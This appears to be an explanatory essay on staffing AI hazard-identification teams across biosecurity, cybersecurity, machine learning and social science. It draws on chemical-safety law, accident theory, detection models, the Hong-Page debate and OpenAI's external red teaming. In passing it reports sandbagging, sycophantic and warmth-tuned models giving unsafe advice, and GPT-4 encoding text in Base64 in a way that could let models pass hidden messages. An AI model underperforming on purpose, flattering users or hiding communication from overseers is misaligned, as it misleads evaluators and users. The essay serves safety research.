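# Assembling expertise to identify AI hazards across biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and society

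## What hazard identification is and why an AI model needs several kinds of specialist

Hazard identification is the organised search for ways a system could cause harm. It comes before risk assessment, in which analysts estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Engineers developed the methods of hazard identification in industries such as chemicals and offshore oil, where a team studies one installation at a time. AI companies and government institutes now face the same task with general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which people use in medicine, software, research and private life. A single model might give useful advice to a would-be poisoner, help a criminal break into a computer network, behave differently in use than it did in testing, or worsen a user's mental illness. Hardly anyone is expert in all of these areas, so the search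 needs a team of specialists.

### The main terms

An imaginary chatbot that answers questions about medicines can illustrate the vocabulary.

A hazard is a property or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm under some conditions. A chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever dose a user proposes is a hazard, even on a day when every proposed dose is correct. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes a similar definition from an international safety standard, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of that harm combined with its severity.

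Hazard identification for the chatbot means that pharmacists, nurses and programmers list the ways an answer could hurt somebody, and only later estimate how likely each one is. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2025), a guidance note from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, advises keeping these two steps separate for all but the simplest facilities. The regulator also warns against removing a hazard from the list because it seems unlikely. A low estimate often depends on the assumption that existing safeguards work.

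Suppose the team then declares that wrong doses, drug interactions and allergies are the only ways the chatbot could injure a patient. This is a completeness claim, the claim that a hazard search has missed nothing important, and it is hard to check. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues for STPA, a technique that looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another, partly because the coverage of an unsystematic search is hard to verify. An earlier study that found nothing is also weak support because, as NOPSEMA points out, that study may have been inadequate.

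A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The chatbot's safety case might argue that hospital pharmacists can use the chatbot because it quotes doses only from an approved list, testers failed to make it depart from that list, and a pharmacist checks every prescription. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers have borrowed the name but tend to write the argument after development has ended, whereas safety engineers build it up from the start of design until the system is retired. In both cases, the argument covers only the hazards someone has identified, so it depends on the list of hazards being complete.

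A threat model describes who could cause what harm to whom, and by what route. For example, a seller of counterfeit pills might use the chatbot to write convincing dosage leaflets that lead buyers to poison themselves. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the common threat models among major AI developers concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The term comes from computer security, and Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to relying on it too heavily. Security work protects a system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety work aims to prevent the system from harming the people and things around it. A threat model built around an attacker would miss the case where the chatbot agrees with a wrong dose, because nobody involved intends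 harm.

Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for harmful capabilities, outputs or weaknesses. In this example, testers would pose as the counterfeiter and try to get the leaflet. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes red teaming similarly, as people actively seeking vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. Red teaming can find hazards that nobody had listed, but testers choose where to probe based on what they know.

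### Why a missed hazard differs from a misjudged one

Suppose an analyst scores each hazard on the list by its probability p and its severity s, and adds up the products:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

If the analyst sets p₂ ten times too low, R is wrong, but the hazard is still listed, so reviewers can dispute the estimate, testers can measure it, and analysts can correct it later from incident reports. A hazard that the team never listed adds nothing to R, however large the real risk, and more careful work on the n listed hazards doesn't change that. Nobody designs a safeguard for it or watches for it after launch. General precautions, such as limits on what the system may do without human approval, may happen to contain it, but nobody can say so in advance. The team can fix the omission only by searching again, and NOPSEMA tells operators to leave time in the schedule for that.

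The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion at ASCO* (2006) describes an accident at Acetylene Services Company, a New Jersey firm with 14 workers. The company made acetylene gas by mixing calcium carbide with water, and it recycled some of the water through a separate line. In winter the workers left a drain valve on that line open overnight to stop it freezing, and the water ran out onto the floor of a wooden shed. The company's 1996 hazard analysis did not identify the drain's position as a hazard. On 25 January 2005 acetylene flowed backwards through the line, past a valve that should have stopped it, and collected in the shed. A heater on the shed wall had surfaces at about 1,100°F, and acetylene ignites by itself at 580°F. The explosion killed three workers.

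To see the danger, someone had to know that the drain stood open on winter nights, which an operator would know, and that gas could travel the wrong way up a water line, which an engineer was more likely to know. The company was due to update its analysis in 2001 but did not, so it lost a second chance to combine the two kinds of knowledge.

A second hazard study helps more when its team has different expertise from the first. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* supposes that one study finds 95% of hazardous events. If there were 400 events, that study would miss 20, and a second study that found 95% of those would miss one. This arithmetic holds only if the second team's blind spots differ from the first team's. If neither team includes a chemist, both will miss the hazards that only a chemist would notice.

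### What the chemical industry requires of a team

American law has long dealt with this by prescribing who must take part. The process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities, and it gave employers until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses. Paragraph (e)(4), in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the online text of the federal regulation, requires:

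- a team with expertise in engineering and process operations;
- at least one employee with experience and knowledge specific to the process under study;
- one member who knows the particular method of analysis.

The guidance attached to the rule allows teams as small as two and lets members join for part of the study. It recommends an impartial leader, and its list of useful knowledge includes how people actually do the work, rather than how the manual describes it. Such knowledge includes facts like the drain in the New Jersey shed.

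Two other parts of the rule matter for the comparison with AI. Before the team meets, the employer must record the toxicity and reactivity of the chemicals, the largest quantity on site, and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure and flow. After the team reports, the employer must resolve its recommendations promptly and set a schedule for the work. Each hazard should therefore end up with a hazard owner, a person or team responsible for examining it and authorized to act on it. A team that meets the same requirements must redo the analysis at least every five years.

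None of this guarantees a full list of hazards. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, still lists the discharge point of a pressure-relief device among the things such teams commonly miss. The device protects the vessel, but the escaping gas can reach a worker or a flame. A company can also miss a hazard that its own staff understand. *Key lessons from incidents* (2021), from the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes an oil refinery whose technical staff knew a great deal about the kind of corrosion affecting its pipes. In 2011 the refinery replaced much of a corroded 12-inch pipe but did not consider that the 8-inch pipe carrying the same fluid might have thinned too. The smaller pipe burst in August 2012 and engulfed nineteen employees in vapour, though nobody was hurt.

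### Why the rule does not fit a general-purpose model

Some roles on a chemical team have clear counterparts at an AI company. The people who built and trained the model fill the role of the engineers. Experts in the method are scarcer, but advocates of STPA point out that a company can train or hire one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts the guidewords of the chemical industry's hazard and operability study, in which a team takes each part of a design and asks what would happen if it deviated in the way each guideword describes. The AI version includes guidewords such as "Partial", "Deferred" and "Assumed", and participants have 90 minutes to work through them without automated help. For teams that review an AI developer's safety case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests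 recruiting people with experience of safety engineering in other industries, AI risk modelling or building tests for models.

The requirement for an employee who knows the specific process is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model. The chemical rule can define a process by its vessels and pipes, but a general-purpose model has no counterpart to these. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that users can turn the same base model to very different tasks through prompts or through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody had defined the operating conditions of these models, and that they have so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that their safety is intractable to evaluate.

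An AI model's users, like its uses, are not fixed. A plant manager knows who works at the plant, but some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can copy and alter it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that a developer cannot recall such a release and that users can remove the model's safeguards at little cost, sometimes by accident.

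Past experience also helps less with general-purpose AI systems. According to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), researchers could build up evidence about predictive policing software because each tool did a narrow job, but no comparable body of evidence exists for general-purpose systems.

One response is to narrow the model's use until the old rule fits. Khlaaf borrows from automated driving the idea of an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting simpler models for many safety-critical jobs. This is sensible advice for a hospital, which can decide what its software is for, but it is much less useful to a developer about to release one model to millions of people. That developer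 can instead replace the missing process expert with several people who each know a field in which the harm would happen. They are a weaker substitute because a plant operator has watched the process run, while a virologist has to imagine what a stranger might do with the model.

### What each group contributes

Biosecurity specialists study protection against deliberate biological harm, while the neighbouring field of biosafety deals with accidents. In AI companies, biosecurity work often falls under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials). These specialists know where laboratory work fails in practice. When a model gives instructions for growing a virus, a programmer can see that they are fluent, but a virologist can see that one step would ruin the culture, or that a passing remark about storage removes the obstacle that stops most beginners. Estimates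 of uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task compared with the tools they already had, depend on that kind of judgement. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) chose participants expecting virologists and geneticists to know what a technology can do, and biosecurity and terrorism experts to know the profiles and incentives of attackers. They did not measure what each group contributed.

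Offensive cybersecurity specialists find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, in this case to test them. When a model reports a software flaw, they can tell whether an intruder could reach it, combine it with others and take over the machine. They also examine the AI system itself as a target, including its data feeds, passwords and the tools it can use. Their work therefore involves both safety and security, as Khlaaf distinguishes them, because an intruder who takes over a model can use it to harm others.

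Machine-learning researchers can interpret test results. If a model fails a virologist's question, it may lack the information, the prompt may have been poor, or the model may have performed below its ability, which is called sandbagging and which researchers have seen in experiments. Biological knowledge alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the model's internal computations, but their tools are still unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that these techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

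Social and clinical scientists know what people do with the answers they get. The same report cites an experiment in which fine-tuning language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies. A clinician can recognise such a reply as dangerous, and a social scientist can ask who is likely to act on it.

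The definition of catastrophic harm can also exclude this last group from the search. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential proposal for AI safety cases counts harms as catastrophic only if they are on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A team that adopts this threshold has little reason to invite a psychiatrist.

### One tool, four questions

A health agency might build an outbreak monitor on a general-purpose model. The tool would read genetic sequences from sewage, clinic notes and local news, and send an alert when something looks unusual. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) suggests it might look for faint early signs that a disease has entered a human population, and signs that it is spreading beyond the first people affected. Each group of specialists would start from a different question about the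 tool.

| Group | Question about the outbreak monitor |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity specialists | Could someone use the tool to learn which pathogens it would fail to notice, or how to make one harder to detect? |
| Offensive cybersecurity specialists | Who can write to the data feeds, and could a false sample or a planted news story set off an alert or suppress one? |
| Machine-learning and interpretability researchers | Does the model respond to signs of disease, or to something that merely went with them in the training data, such as the day on which clinics file their notes? |
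| Social and clinical scientists | What will doctors and officials do after the fifth false alarm, and whose illness never reaches the data because they seldom see a doctor? |

Some hazards span more than one row of the table. People can recognise these boundary hazards only by combining knowledge from two or more fields. Batalis and colleagues report that participants at a workshop on AI for disease monitoring saw that an attacker might corrupt the data or break into the system to create a "smokescreen" of false alarms, which would draw attention away from a real attack or destroy confidence in the monitor. A security tester can show that the false data would get in, a biosecurity specialist can explain why an attacker would want it there, and a clinician can say how soon staff would stop responding to the alarms.

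## Theory: how hazards between fields escape a team of specialists

In the smokescreen attack on the outbreak monitor, the security tester, the biosecurity specialist and the clinician each know one part of the danger, and somebody has to put the parts together. Researchers have described failures to combine such knowledge since the 1970s, in mining, railways, steelworks and government. They worked mostly from inquiries and case studies, which can show how experts miss a hazard that spans their fields, but not how often.

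### When each party knows a different part

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters. In 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales and killed 144 people. In 1968 an express train hit a road transporter on a level crossing at Hixon in England, killing 11. In 1973 a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man killed 50.

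Turner concluded that such disasters have an incubation period in which warning signs accumulate, sometimes for years, while people misread or overlook them. Then some event sets off the disaster. The disasters had features in common, including rigid beliefs within institutions, ignored complaints from outsiders, trouble handling information, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one.

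The crossing at Hixon had new automatic barriers, and a train reached it about 24 seconds after the warning began. That was long enough for a car to cross, but a haulage crew with a police escort drove a 120-ton transformer across at roughly walking pace and needed far longer. Railway staff knew the timing and expected the driver of a slow load to telephone the signalman first. The crew and the police knew the size and speed of the load. Nobody compared the warning time with the time the load needed to cross. The crew were watching the electric wires above the track, which the tall load might have touched. The wires were a real danger, but they also distracted the crew from the timing, because watching them felt like attending to the safety of the crossing.

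Turner called the underlying condition a "variable disjunction of information", in which several parties deal with one situation but interpret it differently because each has slightly different information. They could remove the differences by telling one another everything, but that takes time, and they seldom take the time without a reason. Often, a party would see the reason only if it had the information it lacks. Some of OpenAI's testers, for instance, sensed something odd about a flattering version of ChatGPT before its release in 2025, but their unease was too vague to give anyone a clear reason to stop.

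After a disaster, investigators know which two facts belong together, an advantage the people at Hixon lacked. Turner also chose only cases that had ended in disaster. Information is probably just as scattered in many organisations where nothing goes wrong, so we cannot tell from his three cases how dangerous the scattering is on average.

### Where areas of control meet or overlap

People can hold all the necessary information and still fail to act on it. Jacques Leplat, a French psychologist who studied work and accidents, looked at how organisations divide up control, and the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson built on the idea. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people, machines and managers that should keep a process within safe limits fail to. The STPA technique comes from this model.

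Leplat distinguished boundary areas, where two controllers run neighbouring processes, from overlap areas, where both influence the same process. Leveson retells Leplat's cases in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In one, accidents at a steelworks clustered at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stopped working, and it stayed broken because each department expected the other to repair it.

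Leplat cited a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in overlap areas, where several groups worked at once. These areas made up only a small percentage of all work areas. If they had made up 10%, each would have had, on average, about 18 times as many incidents as an ordinary area. But work that needs several groups may also be more dangerous to begin with, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference.

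Leveson adds cases from aerospace. Before the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999, nobody had tested the rocket's software with the actual data tape for the flight, because every group of testers assumed another group was doing it. In an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990, one pilot switched off his flight director, an instrument that guides the approach, and assumed the other pilot would do the same. The other pilot left his on, which put the aircraft in the wrong descent mode.

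The two kinds of area need different remedies. An AI company's biosecurity team might list the topics a model must refuse, while its security team looks for prompts that defeat refusals in general. Testing whether those prompts unlock the listed topics falls on the boundary between the teams, so a manager has to assign it to someone. If both teams test the same filter and each assumes that the other is covering prompts in Arabic, a third team would probably assume the same, so the teams need to agree on how to divide the work. Leveson also cites Faverge's suggestion that problems increase with the number of management levels between two groups and their nearest common manager. A virologist on contract and a security engineer on staff may have no common manager below the head of the company.

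### The problem of many hands

When nobody is clearly in charge of the boundary between two fields, it is also hard to say afterwards who was at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

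Thompson rejected two common answers, arguing that both distort the idea of responsibility. One holds the person at the top of the hierarchy wholly responsible, and the other holds the group responsible as a collective. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. On the usual reading, people do not act willingly if they act under compulsion or in ignorance.

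When a hazard falls between fields, specialists can unusually easily plead ignorance. The security tester can truthfully say they did not know why anyone would want to fake an outbreak, and the biosecurity specialist that they did not know the data feed was open. Each may be responsible for one feature of the harm without anyone being responsible for the combination.

Some philosophers think such gaps are rarer than they look. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider Thompson's conclusion too hasty, along with Philip Pettit's conclusion that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is (the "problem of no hands"). They trace both conclusions mainly to the method of analysis. If they are right, a careful investigator could often find individuals to hold responsible.

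That would help an inquiry more than a hazard team, which needs someone to act before any harm occurs. Thompson's later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), treats many hands as a problem in the design of complex organisations. A company can decide in advance who must examine a hazard, just as the American chemical rule makes the employer responsible for resolving each recommendation on a schedule. For boundary hazards, the company would have to make someone responsible for the areas between fields as well as for each field.

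### How many boundaries there are

An AI hazard team might cover six fields: biosecurity, offensive cybersecurity, machine learning, interpretability, social science and clinical medicine. Each of n fields can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Similarly, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Fields | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
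| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 |

A company that expands from six fields to seven gains one area of knowledge, but also six new pairs of fields and 15 new combinations of three. The smokescreen attack involves a combination of three fields. If six specialists meet for 90 minutes and divide the time equally among their 15 pairs, each pair gets six minutes, with no time left for combinations of three.

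These are counts of places to look, and many of those places may contain no hazard worth investigating. A team can start with pairs of fields that deal with the same component, such as a data feed or a refusal filter. It should record the pairs it skips so that later readers don't assume someone checked them.

### A simple model of detection

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that one specialist notices a given hazard in their own field. If k specialists search independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

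P(one-field hazard) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.8, one specialist finds the hazard 80% of the time, a team of two 96% and a team of three 99%. For hazards of this kind, a company can make up for individual lapses by hiring more people. But if common training hides a tenth of the hazards from all the recruits, they will never find more than 90%, however many the company hires.

A boundary hazard requires more. Specialist A must notice one part, specialist B must notice the other, and the two must connect what they noticed, which happens with probability c:

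P(boundary hazard) = p_A × p_B × c

| Team | p in each field | c | Chance of finding the boundary hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| More able specialists | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Better connection | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Both improvements | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With c at 0.3, even two perfect specialists would find only 30% of such hazards, and adding more specialists would not raise that limit. Three specialists in each field, each with p = 0.8, would almost always notice both parts, but the chance of finding the hazard would rise only from 0.19 to 0.30. One person with moderate knowledge of both fields could do slightly better. If that person notices each part with probability 0.6 and connects them with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.32.

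These results depend on the starting values. If the specialists are weak but communicate easily, say p = 0.3 and c = 0.8, the chance of success is 0.07, and improving their expertise would help far more than improving their communication. We would have to measure real teams to know which case describes them. Psychologists have come close to measuring c in experiments on whether groups share what only one member knows.

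The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because it treats noticing and connecting as separate events. Half of a boundary hazard often looks harmless. A tester who finds that outsiders can add entries to a news feed may log it as a minor bug and never mention it to the biosecurity specialist. So p may be much lower for half a hazard than for a whole one.

### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

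Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and fishing again. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, then the second catch probably took about half of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it. With hazards, two teams search separately and then compare their lists. If the teams list n₁ and n₂ hazards and m hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

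N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards and the second lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have listed 50 different hazards, so about ten remain undiscovered. If only two hazards were on both lists, the estimated total would be 600. The teams would have listed 68 different hazards, leaving about 532 undiscovered.

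The second figure may mean only that the teams searched in different places. The formula works if a hazard on the first list is as likely to appear on the second list as any other hazard. Specialists from different fields break this condition because they are chosen to find different hazards. Suppose a system has 80 hazards, of which 45 are biological, 33 concern computer security, and two are obvious to everyone. Biologists find 38 of the biological hazards and the two obvious ones, which makes 40. Security testers find 28 of the security hazards and the same two obvious ones, which makes 30. The formula gives a total of 600 hazards when the true number is 80, and the teams have missed only 12.

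Teams that are too much alike produce the opposite error. Suppose virologists can detect only 50 of 100 hazards, and two teams of virologists each find 40 of those 50, with 32 in common. Together they have found 48. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 32, or 50, so the teams would believe that they had missed two hazards when they had missed 52. Boundary hazards would often be among those that virologists can't detect.

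When two lists overlap little, one more match can change the estimate greatly. With lists of 40 and 30 hazards, the estimate is 1,200 for one match, 600 for two and 400 for three. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. A virologist might write "gives usable advice on growing a virus" where a security tester writes "refusals fail on long prompts", and these could be one hazard or two. Capture-recapture is best kept for two independent teams within one field, and even there the estimate covers only hazards that such teams can see.

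### What the Hong-Page theorem proves

Advocates of mixed teams often cite a mathematical result by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the top scorers and a random selection. They summed up their answer as "diversity trumps ability", meaning that the randomly selected group can outperform the top scorers.

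In the Hong-Page theorem, a problem solver is a fixed rule that starts from one possible solution and stops at another that is at least as good. Solvers work in relay, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can improve the solution. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions, of which d is the best.

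| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 averages 3/4 over the four starts and the others average 11/16, so Solver 1 is the best individual. But it gets stuck at b, and so do any number of copies of it. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and Solver 1 can then move from c to d. The three together reach d from every start.

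Hong and Page proved the general result under these assumptions:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and applying the same solver twice adds nothing;
- no solver reaches the best solution from every start;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver moves away from it;
- a single solver has the highest average score.

They then draw solvers at random from the pool and can draw the same solver many times. With probability one, there are group sizes N₁ and N such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers jointly outperform the best N₁ out of N drawn solvers.

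The proof has two parts. First, let m be the chance of drawing the rarest solver. At any solution short of the best, each draw has at least a chance m of producing someone who can improve on it, so the probability that n₁ solvers are all stuck there is at most (1 − m)ⁿ¹. This shrinks towards zero as the group grows, just as the chance of missing a one-field hazard does. Second, when N is large enough, the best N₁ solvers are all copies of the single best solver, so together they do no better than one.

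Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, a team of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and a team of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. In one run, the best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Because these differences were small, choosing a team at random sacrificed very little individual ability.

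### Abigail Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She first gave a counterexample to the theorem in which two solutions have exactly the same value. Solvers can move back and forth between them without improving, and the group may then do no better than its best member. The theorem as published was therefore false, but adding the assumption that no two solutions have the same value repairs it.

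Thompson's larger complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume that the best solver sometimes fails, and their other assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed, so the whole pool must beat copies of one member. Thompson illustrates the random draws with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and the best fifty of 10,000 throws will almost certainly be copies of the same solver. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, and even fifty identical people would divide up the work.

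Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but explained it differently. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing two solvers' step lengths position by position. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

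The College Fix, an American student news site, quotes Page's reply in *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*, an article that sides with Thompson. Page admits that he and Hong left out the assumption about ties, but says that social scientists exclude ties by convention because they have zero probability when values are random. He also grants that the conditions are strong and that ability wins under some other conditions. He says the purpose was to learn whether a random group could ever beat a group of the best.

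That is a much smaller claim than the slogan. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson similarly reads the result as showing that "pick the best individuals" is not true by definition. Romaniega objects that Hong and Page claimed more in 2004, when they wrote that their result addressed the choice between the top twenty applicants and twenty random ones. In his analysis, the theorem compares a single imperfect solver with a group that contains everyone needed to beat it. He also proves an opposite theorem, in which there are no copies, solvers can undo one another's work, and a group selected for ability can beat a fully diverse group whose members are only slightly less able. He draws no social lesson from this, only that the assumptions determine which group wins.

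The most useful reply to Thompson came from new simulations by Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They repeated the original experiment with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then built groups whose members had as many different step lengths as possible between them. These groups clearly beat the random ones, which counts against Thompson's explanation. The advantage came from coverage, the range of methods the members had between them, which Hong and Page's own measure of diversity tracked poorly.

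Grim and colleagues also doubted that the "best" solvers deserved to be called experts. On a random circle, a solver's success on one problem barely predicts its success on the next, so the top scorers are merely lucky. The researchers made the problems more regular by setting random values only at intervals and joining them with straight lines. Even slight regularity let skill carry over from one problem to another. At an average interval of one point, nearly all the top scorers used a step length of 1. Random groups kept their lead until the average interval exceeded four points. Beyond that, the groups of top scorers won narrowly, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 at an interval of six. Random groups regained the lead when the researchers made more methods available, which at an interval of eight meant allowing steps as long as 24.

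By analogy, a company checking for a familiar type of hazard would do well to hire the people with the best record of finding it, while a company facing unfamiliar hazards would do better to hire people who use a wider range of methods. The analogy is loose, and *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022), which reports a further replication, concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. A hazard team's task is also different, because the team often has to give a yes-or-no judgement on whether something is dangerous. The philosopher Hein Duijf points out that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that make such judgements.

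Two of the theorem's assumptions matter especially for boundary hazards. Hong and Page assume that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. For a hazard team, this would mean that every hazard has at least one candidate who can see it, which comes close to assuming the completeness claim that the team hopes to establish. They also assume that all solvers value solutions alike and can take over one another's work without loss, which amounts to setting c to 1 in the detection model. Hong and Page acknowledge that they left out communication, and that people who see a problem differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions. They suggest that firms may want to hire people who see problems in similar ways but use different methods to solve them, whereas a virologist and a security engineer usually differ in both respects.

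## Company records: how AI developers hire and contract specialists

A team cannot find a hazard that none of its members can recognize, so who chooses the members matters greatly. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the company's own staff choose them, and OpenAI describes how in its papers, contract terms and job notices. These documents are useful but one-sided, because OpenAI selected the examples and most are successes.

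### How OpenAI organises outside red teaming

OpenAI has asked outside experts to probe its major models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a red-teaming campaign into four steps. Staff choose the testers, choose the version of the model to test, provide instructions and tools, and turn the findings into repeatable tests.

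Staff start with threat models when choosing specialists. They consider where early tests suggest the new model is more capable, which kinds of content caused problems before, and how customers will probably use the product. They then write questions for each area of testing. Under natural sciences, for example, they ask where the model's abilities change the risk, perhaps by lowering the cost of a task or the expertise it requires. Staff prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and possible autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3.

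In 2023 OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a standing list of experts to call on for particular projects. The call named 26 fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology and child safety, and did not require experience with AI. Members could work as little as five hours a year. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies describe their own practices, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. But a network member who works only five hours a year will probably spend them on their own field rather than on any of the 325 possible pairs of fields.

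Next, staff decide which version of the model the testers will see. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do at worst, but it can be awkward to use and may not show the full abilities of the finished product. Versions with some or all of the safeguards let testers look for gaps in those safeguards. Only the released product has every protection, including user monitoring, but by then the public can use it too.

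Testers' instructions can be open-ended or can specify a threat model and a format for the results. Testers usually record the prompt, the model's answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

The last step is to turn a finding into a reusable test. After outside testers got DALL-E 3 to produce sexual images and images of self-harm, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 write many prompts similar to the testers'. DALL-E 3 receives its requests through a language model, so the staff used another GPT-4 program to check whether that model refused each prompt or rewrote it safely. They could then easily repeat the test on later versions.

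### Why known concerns fill most of the seats

This procedure is partly circular. Staff invite experts in the areas that already worry them, the experts mostly find problems in those areas, and the findings become tests that direct attention there again. If staff leave out a field, the resulting lack of findings can look like a reason to leave it out again.

OpenAI's staff have a good reason to go first, since they have seen early results that outsiders have not. Ahmad and colleagues also write that outside experts can broaden the areas of testing, and they describe two unexpected findings. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could pass compressed or encrypted text to another. Outside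 testing can therefore find hazards that nobody had listed, although the GPT-4o testers were already examining speech, a new feature that would have attracted attention anyway.

Hazards that span fields, such as the smokescreen attack on the outbreak monitor, are harder to find this way. OpenAI's example questions on cybersecurity cover finding and exploiting software flaws, writing deceptive emails and spotting bugs, while those on natural sciences cover the model's scientific abilities and limits. A tester could follow either set closely without asking how false data would affect a health agency.

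The wording of a question can also narrow what experts from an included field examine. OpenAI's example question on violence and self-harm is whether the model refuses to give answers that support or enable them. A psychiatrist might care just as much about a model that never gives such an answer but agrees with a distressed person for weeks. OpenAI describes its questions as illustrations that testers should help to shape, so a psychiatrist could raise this if they were invited and confident enough to do so.

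A company could measure how much the circularity matters by reserving a few places for testers from fields that its threat models ranked low. If those testers found serious hazards about as often as the others, the ranking would be of little use. OpenAI has moved partway towards this by promising to emphasize new perspectives in later campaigns.

### The limits OpenAI names

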